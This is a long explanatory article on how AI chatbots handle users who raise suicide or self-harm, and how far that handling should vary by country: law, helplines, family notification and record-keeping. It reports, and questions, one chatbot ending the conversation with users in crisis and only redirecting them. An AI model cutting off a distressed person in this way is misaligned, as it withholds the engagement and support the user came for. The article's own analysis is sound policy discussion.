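# How an AI model's response to suicide and self-harm should vary between countries

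## What a self-harm response policy decides, and why country matters

A self-harm response policy is the set of rules that settle what an AI product says and does when a user mentions suicide or self-injury. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has such a policy, and so do Google, Meta and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each company offers much the same product to people in a great many countries, and each has to settle how far its rules should change from one country to the next. The answer depends on criminal law, health services, family life, religion and language, and the companies have little agreed guidance to work from. (A reader who is having thoughts of suicide can find a crisis line by country in the online directory Find A Helpline.)

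### Suicide worldwide and in chatbot conversations

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in *Suicide worldwide in 2021* that 727,000 people died by suicide that year. Suicide was the third leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 29. Low- and middle-income countries (those below the World Bank's "high income" group) accounted for 73% of all suicides. The International Association for Suicide Prevention noted in *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) that most of the world's people live in these countries, so the 73% share doesn't show that suicide is more common there. It does mean that a policy written with Americans or Europeans in mind leaves out most of the people at risk.

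These figures are rough, especially for the countries where most suicides occur. According to WHO's *Suicide data*, only 86 of the 183 member states it covers keep death records good enough to count suicides directly. WHO uses statistical models for the other 97, which account for about 61% of suicides. It also thinks suicide is probably under-reported more than most causes of death, partly because suicidal behaviour is illegal in some countries. The 2021 count is also becoming dated, as WHO (2026) has since extended its general cause-of-death estimates to 2023.

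In the best-known estimate for chatbots, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society calculated that the share amounted to about 1.2 million people. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, put weekly users at 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. If the share has held, that is roughly 1.8 million people a week.

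OpenAI warned that its estimate could change materially as its methods and users changed, so it may not have held. The figure excludes people who hint at a wish to be dead without any sign of a plan. It probably includes some who were never in danger, since a detector sensitive enough to catch most real cases also raises false alarms. OpenAI published no breakdown by country with it, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these people live in countries that have a crisis line or in countries that prosecute suicide attempts.

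### How a response comes about

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, divides providers' work into model, product and policy layers. A single message passes through all three. Saltz and Leibowicz started from English-language material and mostly American companies, and they acknowledge that other countries will need more than a translation.

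When someone tells Claude they wish they were dead, how it tends to reply comes from its training. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answers the company considers appropriate, based on feedback from people and on material the company has generated from its own idea of how Claude should behave. On its own site, Anthropic also starts each conversation with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that includes guidance on sensitive subjects. Training and instructions have already made some replies much more likely than others by the time the message arrives, and no one looks up a rule when it does.

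Meanwhile a second, smaller model, called a classifier, scans the conversation for signs of suicidal thinking. It also picks up fiction about suicide and questions from someone worried about a friend. When it finds a match, a banner appears with ways to reach a crisis line, which is a telephone, text or chat service staffed by people trained to help someone in acute distress. The banner's contents depend on the user's location, but the main model's reply doesn't have to. In a reply that OpenAI published in 2025 as an example of good behaviour, the only crisis number was the American one, 988, for use if the user was in the United States.

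The policy layer behind both consists of the written rules and the automated checks and human reviewers that apply them. Anthropic's written protocol, for example, covers training, detection and referral, and has a separate procedure for concerns from outside the company, such as a report from another person.

An app built on a model may not have every layer. Anthropic runs its detection system in its own consumer application, so a developer who builds a different app on the same model gets the trained behaviour but may have to supply the rest. Meta offers developers an optional safety model that can block replies encouraging self-harm. Some layers are also easier to vary by country than others. A provider can change a helpline number by editing a directory, but changing how the model talks about shame or duty requires new instructions or new training, then tests in every language concerned.

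### The decisions inside a policy

A policy has to settle at least six things: how to recognise risk, what to refuse, how to talk, where to refer the user, whether to tell anyone else, and what to record.

Recognition comes first because everything else depends on it, and it begins with a distinction that users themselves may not draw. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan. Non-suicidal self-injury means deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. Many people experience both over time, and Saltz and Leibowicz count past self-injury, along with past attempts, among the most reliable indicators of later suicide risk. But the two call for different help. For self-injury, dialectical behaviour therapy (a structured talking treatment) teaches other ways to cope in the moment, such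 as paced breathing, while taking seriously what the injury does for the person. For suicidal thoughts, a clinician is more likely to draw up a safety plan, a written list, made with the person, of warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make the surroundings safer. If a chatbot treats every mention of self-injury as a suicidal emergency, it will push many users towards services that do not suit their needs, and some will stop mentioning it.

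Even specialists predict suicide badly. Robert Litman, who helped found the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A classifier has the added difficulty that the cases it looks for are rare, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. OpenAI's percentage implies that 1,500 of every million weekly users show explicit signs of planning or intent. A classifier that caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or two in every five flags. A false alarm does little harm when it brings up a banner, but it does much more when it brings a worried relative or a police officer, and how much more depends on the country.

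Refusal is the least disputed of the six. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to offer local crisis resources instead. The other large American providers have similar prohibitions. The harder cases are requests from novelists and researchers, and requests that look harmless until one reads the earlier messages. Anthropic's late-2025 models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that carried a clear risk, and refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless ones. In longer conversations, where distress emerged gradually, its Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately in 86% of test scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%.

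AI companies differed widely in how their models talked to users in crisis when Saltz and Leibowicz compared them in February 2026. Google's Gemini redirected high-risk users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. ChatGPT kept talking, offering sympathy and grounding exercises that draw attention back to the immediate surroundings. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis may do harm. WHO's position, as Euronews (2026) reports it, is that asking someone directly about suicidal thoughts does not increase the risk and can help the person feel understood, so the common fear of planting the idea is a weak reason for holding back. But there is no single clinical standard to copy. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

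A referral points the user to a crisis line, clinic, emergency service or trusted person. Referrals are easy to give, but their effect is hard to judge because the provider seldom learns what happened next. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT for months while hiding them from her parents, her closest friend and her therapist. ChatGPT recommended 988, the US crisis line. It is unclear whether she ever contacted it, and she later died by suicide. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being forced to stay in hospital. A phone number on a screen also offers much less than the "warm handoff" clinicians prefer, in which one helper personally connects the patient with the next.

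A policy also decides whether the provider notifies a third party, such as a guardian, relative, chosen contact or authority, about a user at risk. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature lets an adult name one other adult in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the situation, and if they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that includes none of the conversation. The feature does nothing for users who have not set it up, as NPR's reporter confirmed in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not, out of respect for users' privacy.

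The last decision is what to record, and it gets the least public attention. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only where there is a serious safety concern. These notes are useful because a request can look innocent on its own but alarming beside what the same person wrote last week. In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases that ran across several conversations, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. But a court or police force might ask for a stored note that a named person has spoken of suicide, and users' reasons to fear that differ between countries.

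### One message from three places

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists unsolved problems that include how to detect risk across cultures and how to obey legal mandates that may conflict between jurisdictions. A single message can raise both problems, as when someone types in English, "I can't go on and nobody here can know."

The first half is ambiguous. The writer may mean suicide, exhaustion, or a marriage or job that has become unbearable, so a careful listener would ask. The second half seems to rule out the help that most policies recommend, which is support from people nearby. The writer doesn't explain why, but may be afraid of gossip, a violent relative, losing a job or being arrested. The model also can't tell from the word "here" which country the writer is in.

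If the message came from Montreal, it would matter whether the writer would rather talk in French, English or an immigrant family's language, and whether a crisis line can answer in that language at that hour. It would also matter under what conditions the line's staff send an ambulance or the police without the caller's consent, and whether the law requires anyone who learns of the message to act on it. "Here" might mean a shared flat, a workplace or a parental home, and the people the writer needs to be wary of would be different in each.

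If the message comes from Lahore, the provider would need to consider sooner whether attempting suicide is an offence, whether police and hospitals act on that law, and whether asking for help can expose the person to it. The provider would also need to know whether a confidential service answers in Urdu or Punjabi. Relatives may be the person's best protection or the people who must not find out, and they may be able to read the conversation on the person's phone. Faith could give the person a reason to stay alive or make them dread having had suicidal thoughts.

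In a rural district of Malawi the law matters too, but so does whether the writer can reach help. There may be no crisis line they can reach by phone, or they may be unable to afford the call. The nearest clinic with anyone trained to help may be far away, and neighbours who see them walking there might guess what they want to hide. The writer has used English but may think in Chichewa or Tumbuka, and if they change language partway through, the model might miss signs of suicide risk or self-harm.

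There are four views on how much of the response should depend on these facts. The first is that a provider should apply a single policy in every country, so that all three people get the same protection and the same quality of answer. The second, which most companies take, is to keep common rules for matters such as refusing to give instructions for self-harm, and change only local settings such as helpline numbers. The third is that the provider should follow the law of each country where it operates, including any rules on reporting, minors and forbidden content. The fourth and most far-reaching is that the conversation itself should change, with the model speaking about family, faith and shame in ways that suit the user's culture.

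## The case for one policy in every country

A single policy can produce different replies in different countries. For example, a rule to offer a crisis line that answers where the user is would give different telephone numbers in Montreal and Lahore. Supporters of a single policy oppose changing the rule itself between countries, so that the model refuses, asks questions or keeps a confidence in one country but not in another. They can appeal to equal rights to life and health, professional guidance meant for the whole world, the speed at which laws on suicide change, and the risk that a version made for a poor country will be worse.

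### Equal rights to life and health

The human rights argument has three premises. Everyone has the same right to life and to the highest attainable standard of health, whatever country they live in. Companies must respect those rights wherever they operate. And giving someone in a suicidal crisis a less careful answer because of where they live respects their rights less than other people's. If all three are true, a provider can't justify weaker protection in Malawi than in Canada.

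The rights come from treaties, which bind states. For companies, the main text is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which its Human Rights Council endorsed that year. The principles create no new obligations in international law, but they set a standard of conduct for every business. That standard applies even where the local government neglects its own duties, and obeying local law is not enough to meet it.

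The claim that a less careful answer infringes a right is harder to defend. Under the UN's definition, a company respects rights by not infringing them and by addressing any harm it is involved in. A chatbot that gives someone instructions for suicide plainly contributes to harm, but one that replies kindly and leaves out a helpline has failed to help, which is not obviously the same thing. Supporters of a uniform policy can answer that the UN's commentary counts omissions among a company's activities, and that a provider that invites people to confide in its product is more than a bystander. Even so, the argument is stronger for a uniform rule against giving instructions than for uniform rules about details of the conversation, such as whether to mention a helpline.

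Respecting people equally may also mean giving them different advice, because a suggestion to call the police might save a life in one country but lead to an arrest in another. According to the same commentary, all companies have the same responsibility everywhere, but local conditions can change the risks their work creates.

### When national law conflicts with rights

In a country where attempting suicide is a crime, the government might order AI providers to hand over the names of users who disclose an attempt. Under Principle 23, a company facing such a conflict should comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights, and where it cannot fully do both, it should look for ways to honour the rights. If local conditions make full respect impossible, it should go as far as it can and be able to show what it did. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot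 address every harm at once should begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible, and a risk of death meets both criteria.

The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) lists several options for a company in this position, including interpreting the law narrowly, delaying compliance, practising "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country. Each has drawbacks. Non-compliance is hard to reconcile with the instruction to obey all applicable laws, and it may put local staff at risk. Leaving takes the product away from the people the company wanted to protect.

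David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, applied the principles to internet platforms in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018). The legal affairs site Lawfare (2018) called it the first UN report on the regulation of what users post online. Kaye recommended that a company accept a government's demand only if it is in writing, comes from a valid authority and has a specific legal basis. If the demand still looks wrong, he said, the company should ask the government to clarify or change it, seek help from civil society and other companies, and explore a legal challenge. He also recommended that companies resolve any ambiguity in favour of users' rights, and publish governments' demands and their own responses.

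Azerbaijan told Kaye that it prohibits propaganda of suicide. A nervous provider might read "propaganda" in a ban like that to include any frank conversation about wanting to die. On a narrow reading, the word covers only the promotion of suicide, and supportive conversation can continue.

Kaye also argued that platforms should take human rights law as their global standard, rather than their own private interests or the varying laws of states. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, had hoped that the company could better reflect the values of communities in different places. Kaye replied that human rights law already supplied the process and the standards, and that national laws were unsuitable for companies seeking common norms for users from many cultures.

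Kaye's report applies only partly to chatbots, because it is about users' posts and free expression. A platform decides whether to leave up what someone else wrote, whereas a chatbot's provider trained the system that wrote the reply. That probably makes the provider more responsible for the reply, since the UN principles require more of a company that causes harm than of one merely linked to it. But a presumption in favour of leaving speech up, though sensible for a platform, offers little help in deciding what a model should tell a suicidal user.

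### Guidance written for the whole world

If specialists agree across cultures on how to talk safely about suicide, a provider can train one model on that agreement instead of inventing national versions. The obvious candidate for such an agreement is WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023), the fourth version of a guide that first appeared in 2000. WHO produced it with the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP).

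The guide draws on more than 100 studies of how news and other media affect suicidal behaviour. Across the best of these studies, suicide rates rose by an average of 13% in the month or two after sensational coverage of a celebrity's suicide. Stories about people who came through a crisis tend to slightly reduce suicidal thoughts among vulnerable audiences.

WHO therefore advises journalists to leave out the method, the place and the contents of any note. They should not romanticise suicide, present it as a solution to problems or attribute it to a single cause. They should tell readers where to find help, but name only a few services, because a long list can overwhelm people, and check the contact details regularly. If no local service is open around the clock, an international one may be suitable. WHO also discourages the phrase "committed suicide", because it implies a crime.

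WHO wrote this guidance mainly for journalists and editors, who address a large audience, usually about someone else's death. A chatbot talks with one person about that person's own life, and it can ask a question and wait for the answer. Advice on headlines and photographs doesn't apply to chatbots, and reporters seldom need the skill a chatbot needs most, keeping a conversation going with someone in danger.

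The #chatsafe guidelines come closer. Orygen, an Australian youth mental health institute, developed them in 2018 to help young people communicate safely about suicide on social media, and they include a section on responding to someone who is suicidal. *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023) revised them and added guidance on self-harm. It used the Delphi method, in which panels rate proposed statements over successive rounds until they agree. Panels of 29 suicide prevention professionals and 74 young people began with 427 statements, and the final guidelines contain 191.

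This guidance is also for people, and not all of the statements the panels considered would suit a chatbot. One was that a young person should reply to a worrying post without judgement, assumptions or interruptions, which a chatbot could do too. Another was that they should inform a trusted adult, which a chatbot usually can't do. The panels also considered whether young people should report suicide pacts to the police, which could get the people involved jailed in a country that prosecutes suicide attempts.

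The organisations behind this guidance do not treat it as ready for use everywhere either. WHO says its principles apply across cultures, but it also calls translation and local adaptation "a prerequisite for its effectiveness". Most of the underlying studies come from high-income countries, although researchers have also found rises in suicides or suicide attempts after celebrity suicides in Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. Orygen's original *#chatsafe* guidelines now exist in versions for 12 countries. For a Canadian edition aimed at parents and carers, Orygen worked with the Mental Health Commission of Canada and consulted people there. This is a precedent for a common core with local editions, and a provider that cited it in support of a single worldwide policy would be leaving out the local adaptation.

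### Laws that change and versions that fall behind

A policy that follows national law goes out of date whenever the law changes. IASP records recent changes in its *Policy Position on the Decriminalisation of Attempted Suicide* (2019, updated 2026). Six countries have decriminalised attempted suicide since 2020, beginning with Singapore. But Jordan introduced penalties for attempts in public places in 2022, and in May 2026 a Pakistani court restored the penalties that parliament had removed four years earlier. Kenya's High Court declared the offence unconstitutional in January 2025, but parliament has yet to repeal it. Nigeria's cabinet approved decriminalisation in August 2026, but an attempt remains a crime until the National Assembly changes the law.

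Someone in Nairobi who asks whether they could be arrested for attempting suicide needs a careful answer, and a model trained on older text may give a confident, outdated one. That is a good reason to keep national law out of a model's training, where it is slow to correct, but a much weaker reason to avoid local settings altogether. There have been only about ten legal changes in six years, so a provider with a competent lawyer could keep a table of the world's laws on attempted suicide and update it on the day a judgment comes out. A model under a uniform policy would still have to answer the user in Nairobi. A stock assurance that seeking help is always confidential would be simpler to maintain but false in some countries.

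The more serious worry is that some countries would get inferior versions. Every national version needs its own clinicians, tests and upkeep. Companies tend to spend money where customers pay and regulators are watching, so versions for poorer countries are likely to get less of all three. Yet people in those countries often have the fewest other places to turn, and would lose most from a bad reply. Under a single policy, users everywhere get the same protection. If an American lawsuit forces a provider to fix a dangerous behaviour, users in Malawi get the fix too.

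There is little evidence of this from chatbots, and the nearest precedents come from Kaye's report. After a three-year ban on YouTube in Pakistan, Google set up a local version that was open to government demands to remove "offensive" content. The cause there was political pressure rather than cost-cutting, but the case suggests a further danger, that a separate national version makes it easier for a government to demand changes. Kaye wanted companies to assess the effects on human rights before launching one. The report also contains a small sign of where companies cut costs. They generally published their terms of service in local languages, but not the transparency reports and blog posts that explained how the rules worked.

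A single policy can also get worse, and the change then affects users in every country. Kaye warned that if governments could order the removal of content worldwide, the most restrictive censors would benefit. Similarly, a provider that used one policy and wanted to stay in every market could end up with a model that talks about suicide only as freely as the strictest government allows.

### Whether a universal policy is an American one

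The main objection to a universal policy is that, in practice, its writers are mostly American. Saltz and Leibowicz acknowledge that in their primer, and at the workshop for which they prepared it, "English, skewed to the United States, was the primary focus", because most of the prominent AI companies are based there. Partnership on AI held the workshop at OpenAI's offices in New York. The primer's list of higher-risk groups includes military veterans and American Indian and Alaska Native communities, and the health privacy law it discusses is American. This focus is reasonable because the primer is about American products, and Saltz and Leibowicz expect other countries to need an adapted version.

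Research on users can be skewed in the same way. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 experts. All the respondents lived in the United States, and the experts' organisations were based there too. Respondents had often turned to AI because they could not reach a professional or were afraid of burdening other people. The paper concludes that a chatbot should serve as a bridge to human contact by making the user readier to take a positive step. That is sensible advice if the user has somebody safe to contact. Even the #chatsafe team, which worked in Australia, searched the academic literature in only four languages (English, French, Spanish and Russian) and other documents only in English.

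A familiar problem is that a model gives an American helpline number to someone in another country, but a provider can correct a number. It is harder to notice an assumption that a suicidal crisis is a private health matter, that telephoning a stranger is normal, or that the police will help when they arrive. Even in the United States, not everyone can rely on the police to help. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that emergency interventions can be dangerous for minorities who are at higher risk of police violence. Kaye warned in 2018 that automated moderation based on a company's understanding of its home country risks serious discrimination against users elsewhere. In 2026 WHO brought together more than 30 experts, who discussed young people's use of AI tools "neither designed nor tested for mental health", as HTN's *WHO issues three recommendations for responsible AI use in mental health* (2026)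 reports. Their recommendations included tailoring mental health support tools to culture, language and context, according to EMJ's *Experts Flag AI as Public Mental Health Concern*.

Defenders of a single policy can reasonably reply that a rule's origin doesn't settle whether it is right, and that refusing to give a suicidal person instructions isn't only an American custom. The experts who reviewed WHO's guide worked in Accra, Dhaka, Karachi, Tehran and Beijing as well as in Western cities. Local versions wouldn't necessarily be less American, either. If the same staff in San Francisco wrote a version for Pakistan, it would reflect an American idea of Pakistan, which could be worse than a common rule. The better remedy is to change who helps write the policy. Under Principle 18 of the United Nations text, companies should consult the people their products may affect, in a way that takes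 account of language, and should repeat their assessments before a launch or a major change of policy. Kaye wanted cultural and linguistic expertise in every market where a platform operates.

This reply is a stronger defence of the common rules than of the single policy. Consultation is only worthwhile if it can change the result, and people in Lahore and Lilongwe may well say they need different things. If they do, a provider that listens to them can't give both the same advice.

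Despite the objection, the argument from equal rights still supports a minimum standard of protection in every country, but it doesn't require identical responses. The argument against inferior versions also still applies, but it counts against a common policy too, because if that policy suits Americans best, everyone else already gets an inferior version under identical rules. The worldwide guidance supports only a small set of common rules, which are to give no details of methods, never present suicide as a solution and offer accurate information about help. The speed of legal change is only a reason to put national law somewhere easy to edit, and has little to do with who writes the policy.

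A provider would therefore have to protect people equally well in every country, and it can find out whether it does only by measuring. It could run the same tests for missed warning signs and harmful replies in every country and language it serves, have local clinicians judge the answers, and hold back any local version that did worse than the common one. If the common version did worse in Chichewa than in English, applying the same rules to everyone would not justify the difference.

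## Common rules with local helplines, the approach most companies take

Most large AI companies use the same rules on suicide and self-harm worldwide and change only where they send people for help. A user in Lahore who asks for instructions should get the same sympathetic refusal as a user in Montreal, but with a different helpline number. The reasoning is that instructions are as dangerous in one country as in another, and that a suicidal person anywhere is likely to do better with a listener who doesn't judge them. The helplines vary because a number that works in Canada won't work in Pakistan.

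### How the fixed and local parts fit together

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, shows the division in detail. It gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody, including OpenAI, can override a "root" rule in a conversation. Only OpenAI can change the rules at the next level. Developers or users can change the defaults below those by asking, and a hint is enough to override the lowest rules, called "guidelines". For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

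The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a root rule. Under the same rule, the model should tell users that they are not alone and that people and resources can help, and should always advise getting immediate help if they are in imminent danger. The rule applies whether users state suicidal thoughts or only hint at them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an everyday item that could be dangerous to someone suicidal. The approved reply responds to the distress and doesn't answer the shopping question.

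Most of the guidance on manner is lower down, among the defaults. The model should acknowledge what the user feels, avoid judging or diagnosing, and never change the subject or quit the conversation. OpenAI marks a reply as a violation if it tells a suicidal user about the many great things there are to live for. Under the same default, the model should offer crisis resources where appropriate, "ideally tailored to the user's location". Giving a local number therefore follows the common rules and needs no exception to them.

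Since these are defaults, a developer who builds an app for one country can tell the model to speak more formally or to ask about family sooner, but not to help with self-harm. OpenAI has promised to give itself less freedom in ChatGPT than developers have.

### What OpenAI will and won't localise

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) explains how far the company will adapt its models for particular countries. Many governments want AI that suits their own languages, laws and norms, but few can build an advanced model themselves. Through a programme called OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI adapts its global model for them. In one pilot, students in Estonia use a version of ChatGPT that incorporates the local curriculum.

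OpenAI said that localising ChatGPT and its other consumer products might affect language or tone, but promised it would not change "the substance or balance of facts". If a law forces the company to leave something out, it will tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why. It will also identify anything it has added.

The statement does not mention self-harm, but its promise would affect how ChatGPT responds to it. If a government ordered ChatGPT to warn suicidal users that an attempt is a crime, ChatGPT would have to mark the warning as an addition. If the government banned any mention of foreign helplines, ChatGPT would have to tell the user that it had left out a source of help. Either notice could alarm someone in crisis. But without these notices, the user might mistake the government's warning for the model's own advice or conclude that no help existed.

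OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec likewise says that in consumer products, customisation, personalisation and localisation "(except as it relates to legal compliance)" should never override a principle above the level of a guideline. The defaults on mental health are above that level. A national version of ChatGPT could therefore sound different, but it couldn't judge suicidal users or change the subject unless a law required it.

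OpenAI has revised the Spec three times since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a December 2025 revision that added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and an August 2026 revision that dealt partly with how models should relate to teenagers. The third revision, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and judged them philosophically and practically similar. The exception for legal compliance has therefore probably survived in some form, although its wording may have changed.

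### If a state demands the names of users at risk

The February statement explains what legal compliance means for the content of replies. It doesn't cover reporting users to the authorities, which could harm users far more. If a country that prosecutes suicide attempts ordered OpenAI to report everyone who disclosed one, the promise to flag omissions and additions would not protect users. The company could send the report to the police without changing its reply.

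Elsewhere, OpenAI's October 2025 Spec tells models not to apply hidden instructions quietly if that would mislead the user, but it exempts instructions marked as confidential, and a secret government order might well be marked that way. The rule governs the model's replies, so it wouldn't cover a report to the police, which would come from the company.

OpenAI's "red-line principles" offer more protection. They cover every deployment of its models and state no exception for local law. They forbid anyone to use the models for persecution or mass surveillance, and they commit OpenAI to safeguarding people's privacy. Obeying an order to hand over all suicidal users for prosecution would seem to breach both the ban and the privacy commitment. It is less clear how the principles apply to a court order for one person's records, or to a duty to alert a health service. Some governments will also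 want companies to tell a relative rather than the police, as China does by requiring them to contact guardians.

These commitments leave open several things a user would want to know. Would ChatGPT warn people about a reporting duty before they disclosed anything? Would OpenAI treat a letter from a ministry as law, or wait for a court? Would it leave the country if it lost? In 2018, Kaye advised internet platforms to insist on a written demand from a valid authority with a specific legal basis, which would settle the second question. A company can also limit the damage in advance by storing less data, since it can't hand over a conversation it has already deleted.

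### Six companies compared

The common rules are common only within each company, as the table below shows for the six developers in Saltz and Leibowicz's comparison.

| Company and product | What sets off a crisis response | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | The model recognises distress, including indirect signs | Sympathy, grounding exercises and a crisis line |
| Anthropic (Claude) | A classifier detects possible suicide or self-harm risk | A reply from the model and a crisis banner |
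| Google (Gemini) | A filter rates self-harm as highly probable | Crisis resources, with no further conversation |
| Meta (Llama) | An optional safety model, if the developer has turned it on | Whatever the developer has chosen, such as a block or a banner |
| xAI (Grok) | No trigger described | Crisis resources, reportedly not every time |
| DeepSeek | No published policy on self-harm | No published policy on self-harm |

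Saltz and Leibowicz warn that the table is not a ranking and can't show everything the companies do. Parts of it were already old at the time, such as the xAI policy from January 2025, and every company in it has since replaced its models. Still, someone in Montreal who switched from ChatGPT to Gemini would probably have noticed a bigger change than someone who moved to Lahore and kept using ChatGPT.

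Age limits also vary between companies. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, xAI allows them from 13, and DeepSeek's terms refer to each country's age-restriction laws. DeepSeek's age rule therefore varied by country before the company had published any rule on self-harm.

Developers who build apps on Meta's Llama models make most of these decisions themselves, although Meta's usage policy forbids using Llama for suicide or self-harm. Whether a user in Malawi sees a Malawian helpline number depends on the app's developer, who may not have considered users there.

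### Where the numbers come from

A product can look up a crisis number in a directory and display it, or the model can write one from memory. Claude's banner uses a directory. Anthropic said in December 2025 that the entries come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of verified helplines in more than 170 countries and also runs Find A Helpline. The number of countries doesn't show how many of the helplines answer at night, or in which languages. Saltz and Leibowicz report that Anthropic also has a partnership with IASP.

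Numbers written into a reply are harder to keep correct. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce several chatbots' replies to a user looking for a method of suicide. One reply gives 988 for the United States and Canada and 111 for the United Kingdom, then describes three American services, and links to Find A Helpline only at the end. Another is a brief refusal with a link to an IASP web page. In either case, a person in Lilongwe would have to follow a link and search for a service when even a small task may be too much.

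The longer reply also contains mistakes that matter outside the United States. It lists 988 as available in English and Spanish, which is true of the American service. Canada's separate 988 service answers in English and French, so the reply would mislead a French speaker in Montreal. The reply also describes the services it lists first, including "local emergency services", as free, confidential and available at all hours. No company can promise that about emergency services in every country, and promising confidentiality could be dangerous where attempting suicide is a crime.

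Even OpenAI's Spec has an example answer that directs an American user to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, a name the service dropped in 2022. The number is correct, so the error is harmless, but details written into a fixed text easily go out of date. If the model is told to look them up in a directory, an editor can correct them once for everyone.

Keeping a helpline directory current is slow work. Besides a working number, a useful entry records the opening hours, the languages, the cost of a call from a mobile phone, whether the line serves everyone or only a group such as children or veterans, and whether staff ever send the police without the caller's consent. A checker has to ask the service about most of this, then call at different hours to see whether anyone answers. Many lines rely on volunteers or short-term grants and can close without notice, so each entry needs a date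 for its next check, and the editor should remove any entry that nobody can confirm. WHO gives journalists similar advice about checking contact details, and a chatbot has more reason to follow it because it may give out the same number thousands of times a day.

The directory also has to cover places with no working helpline. In the Spec's examples, OpenAI has the model tell people outside the United States to check with their local health services. That may be enough in Montreal, where those services exist, but a user in a rural district of Malawi may find none. How often chatbots give the right number, which outside tests have checked, is a separate problem and depends on whether the system knows where the user is.

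### Trusted Contact, step by step

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which alerts someone the user has chosen, works nearly the same way wherever OpenAI offers it. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes how it works.

The user first nominates one person in the settings. They must supply an email address and can add a phone number. ChatGPT then sends the person an invitation by email, text message, WhatsApp or the app itself. The invitation includes the user's name and email address and explains the role. The person has a week to accept. If they decline or don't reply, ChatGPT tells the user, who can choose somebody else. A contact who accepts can withdraw later.

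Once enrolled, the contact receives an alert only if both automated monitoring and trained reviewers find a serious concern about suicide. ChatGPT warns the user before the review, and OpenAI says no reviewer will read the conversation without this warning. The warning gives the user some control, although by then a stranger may be about to read what they wrote.

The notice encourages the contact to check in and gives the reason, but leaves out the conversation. The reason given in OpenAI's sample is that the named user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". That sentence alone reveals a great deal where people share phones or where attempting suicide is a crime, and a WhatsApp message may appear on a screen that other people can see.

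Trusted Contact is available in "most countries and territories". Users and contacts must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. Younger users have parental controls instead, which can notify a parent or guardian. Trusted Contact works only with personal accounts, not in shared workspaces, including those for education. OpenAI's localised pilot in Estonia is part of its education product, so students can't set up a trusted contact in that version. This is because of the account type rather than the country, but it shows how a national version can end up with fewer protections than the ordinary product.

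Because users choose the contact, OpenAI doesn't have to know whether families in a given country tend to protect a suicidal relative or punish them. A woman in Lahore can name a friend in Karachi instead of her brothers. This is the design's main attraction for a company with users everywhere. But the user needs somebody safe to name, and the feature doesn't show whether telling a relative helps.

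Trusted Contact also depends on users knowing that it exists. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users she asked had never received a notice about it. When a colleague opened a new account in September 2026, ChatGPT didn't mention the feature during sign-up. When they asked about it by voice, ChatGPT first suggested that they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who is typing and shows signs of suicidal thoughts and significant distress. The company described adoption as good but gave no figures.

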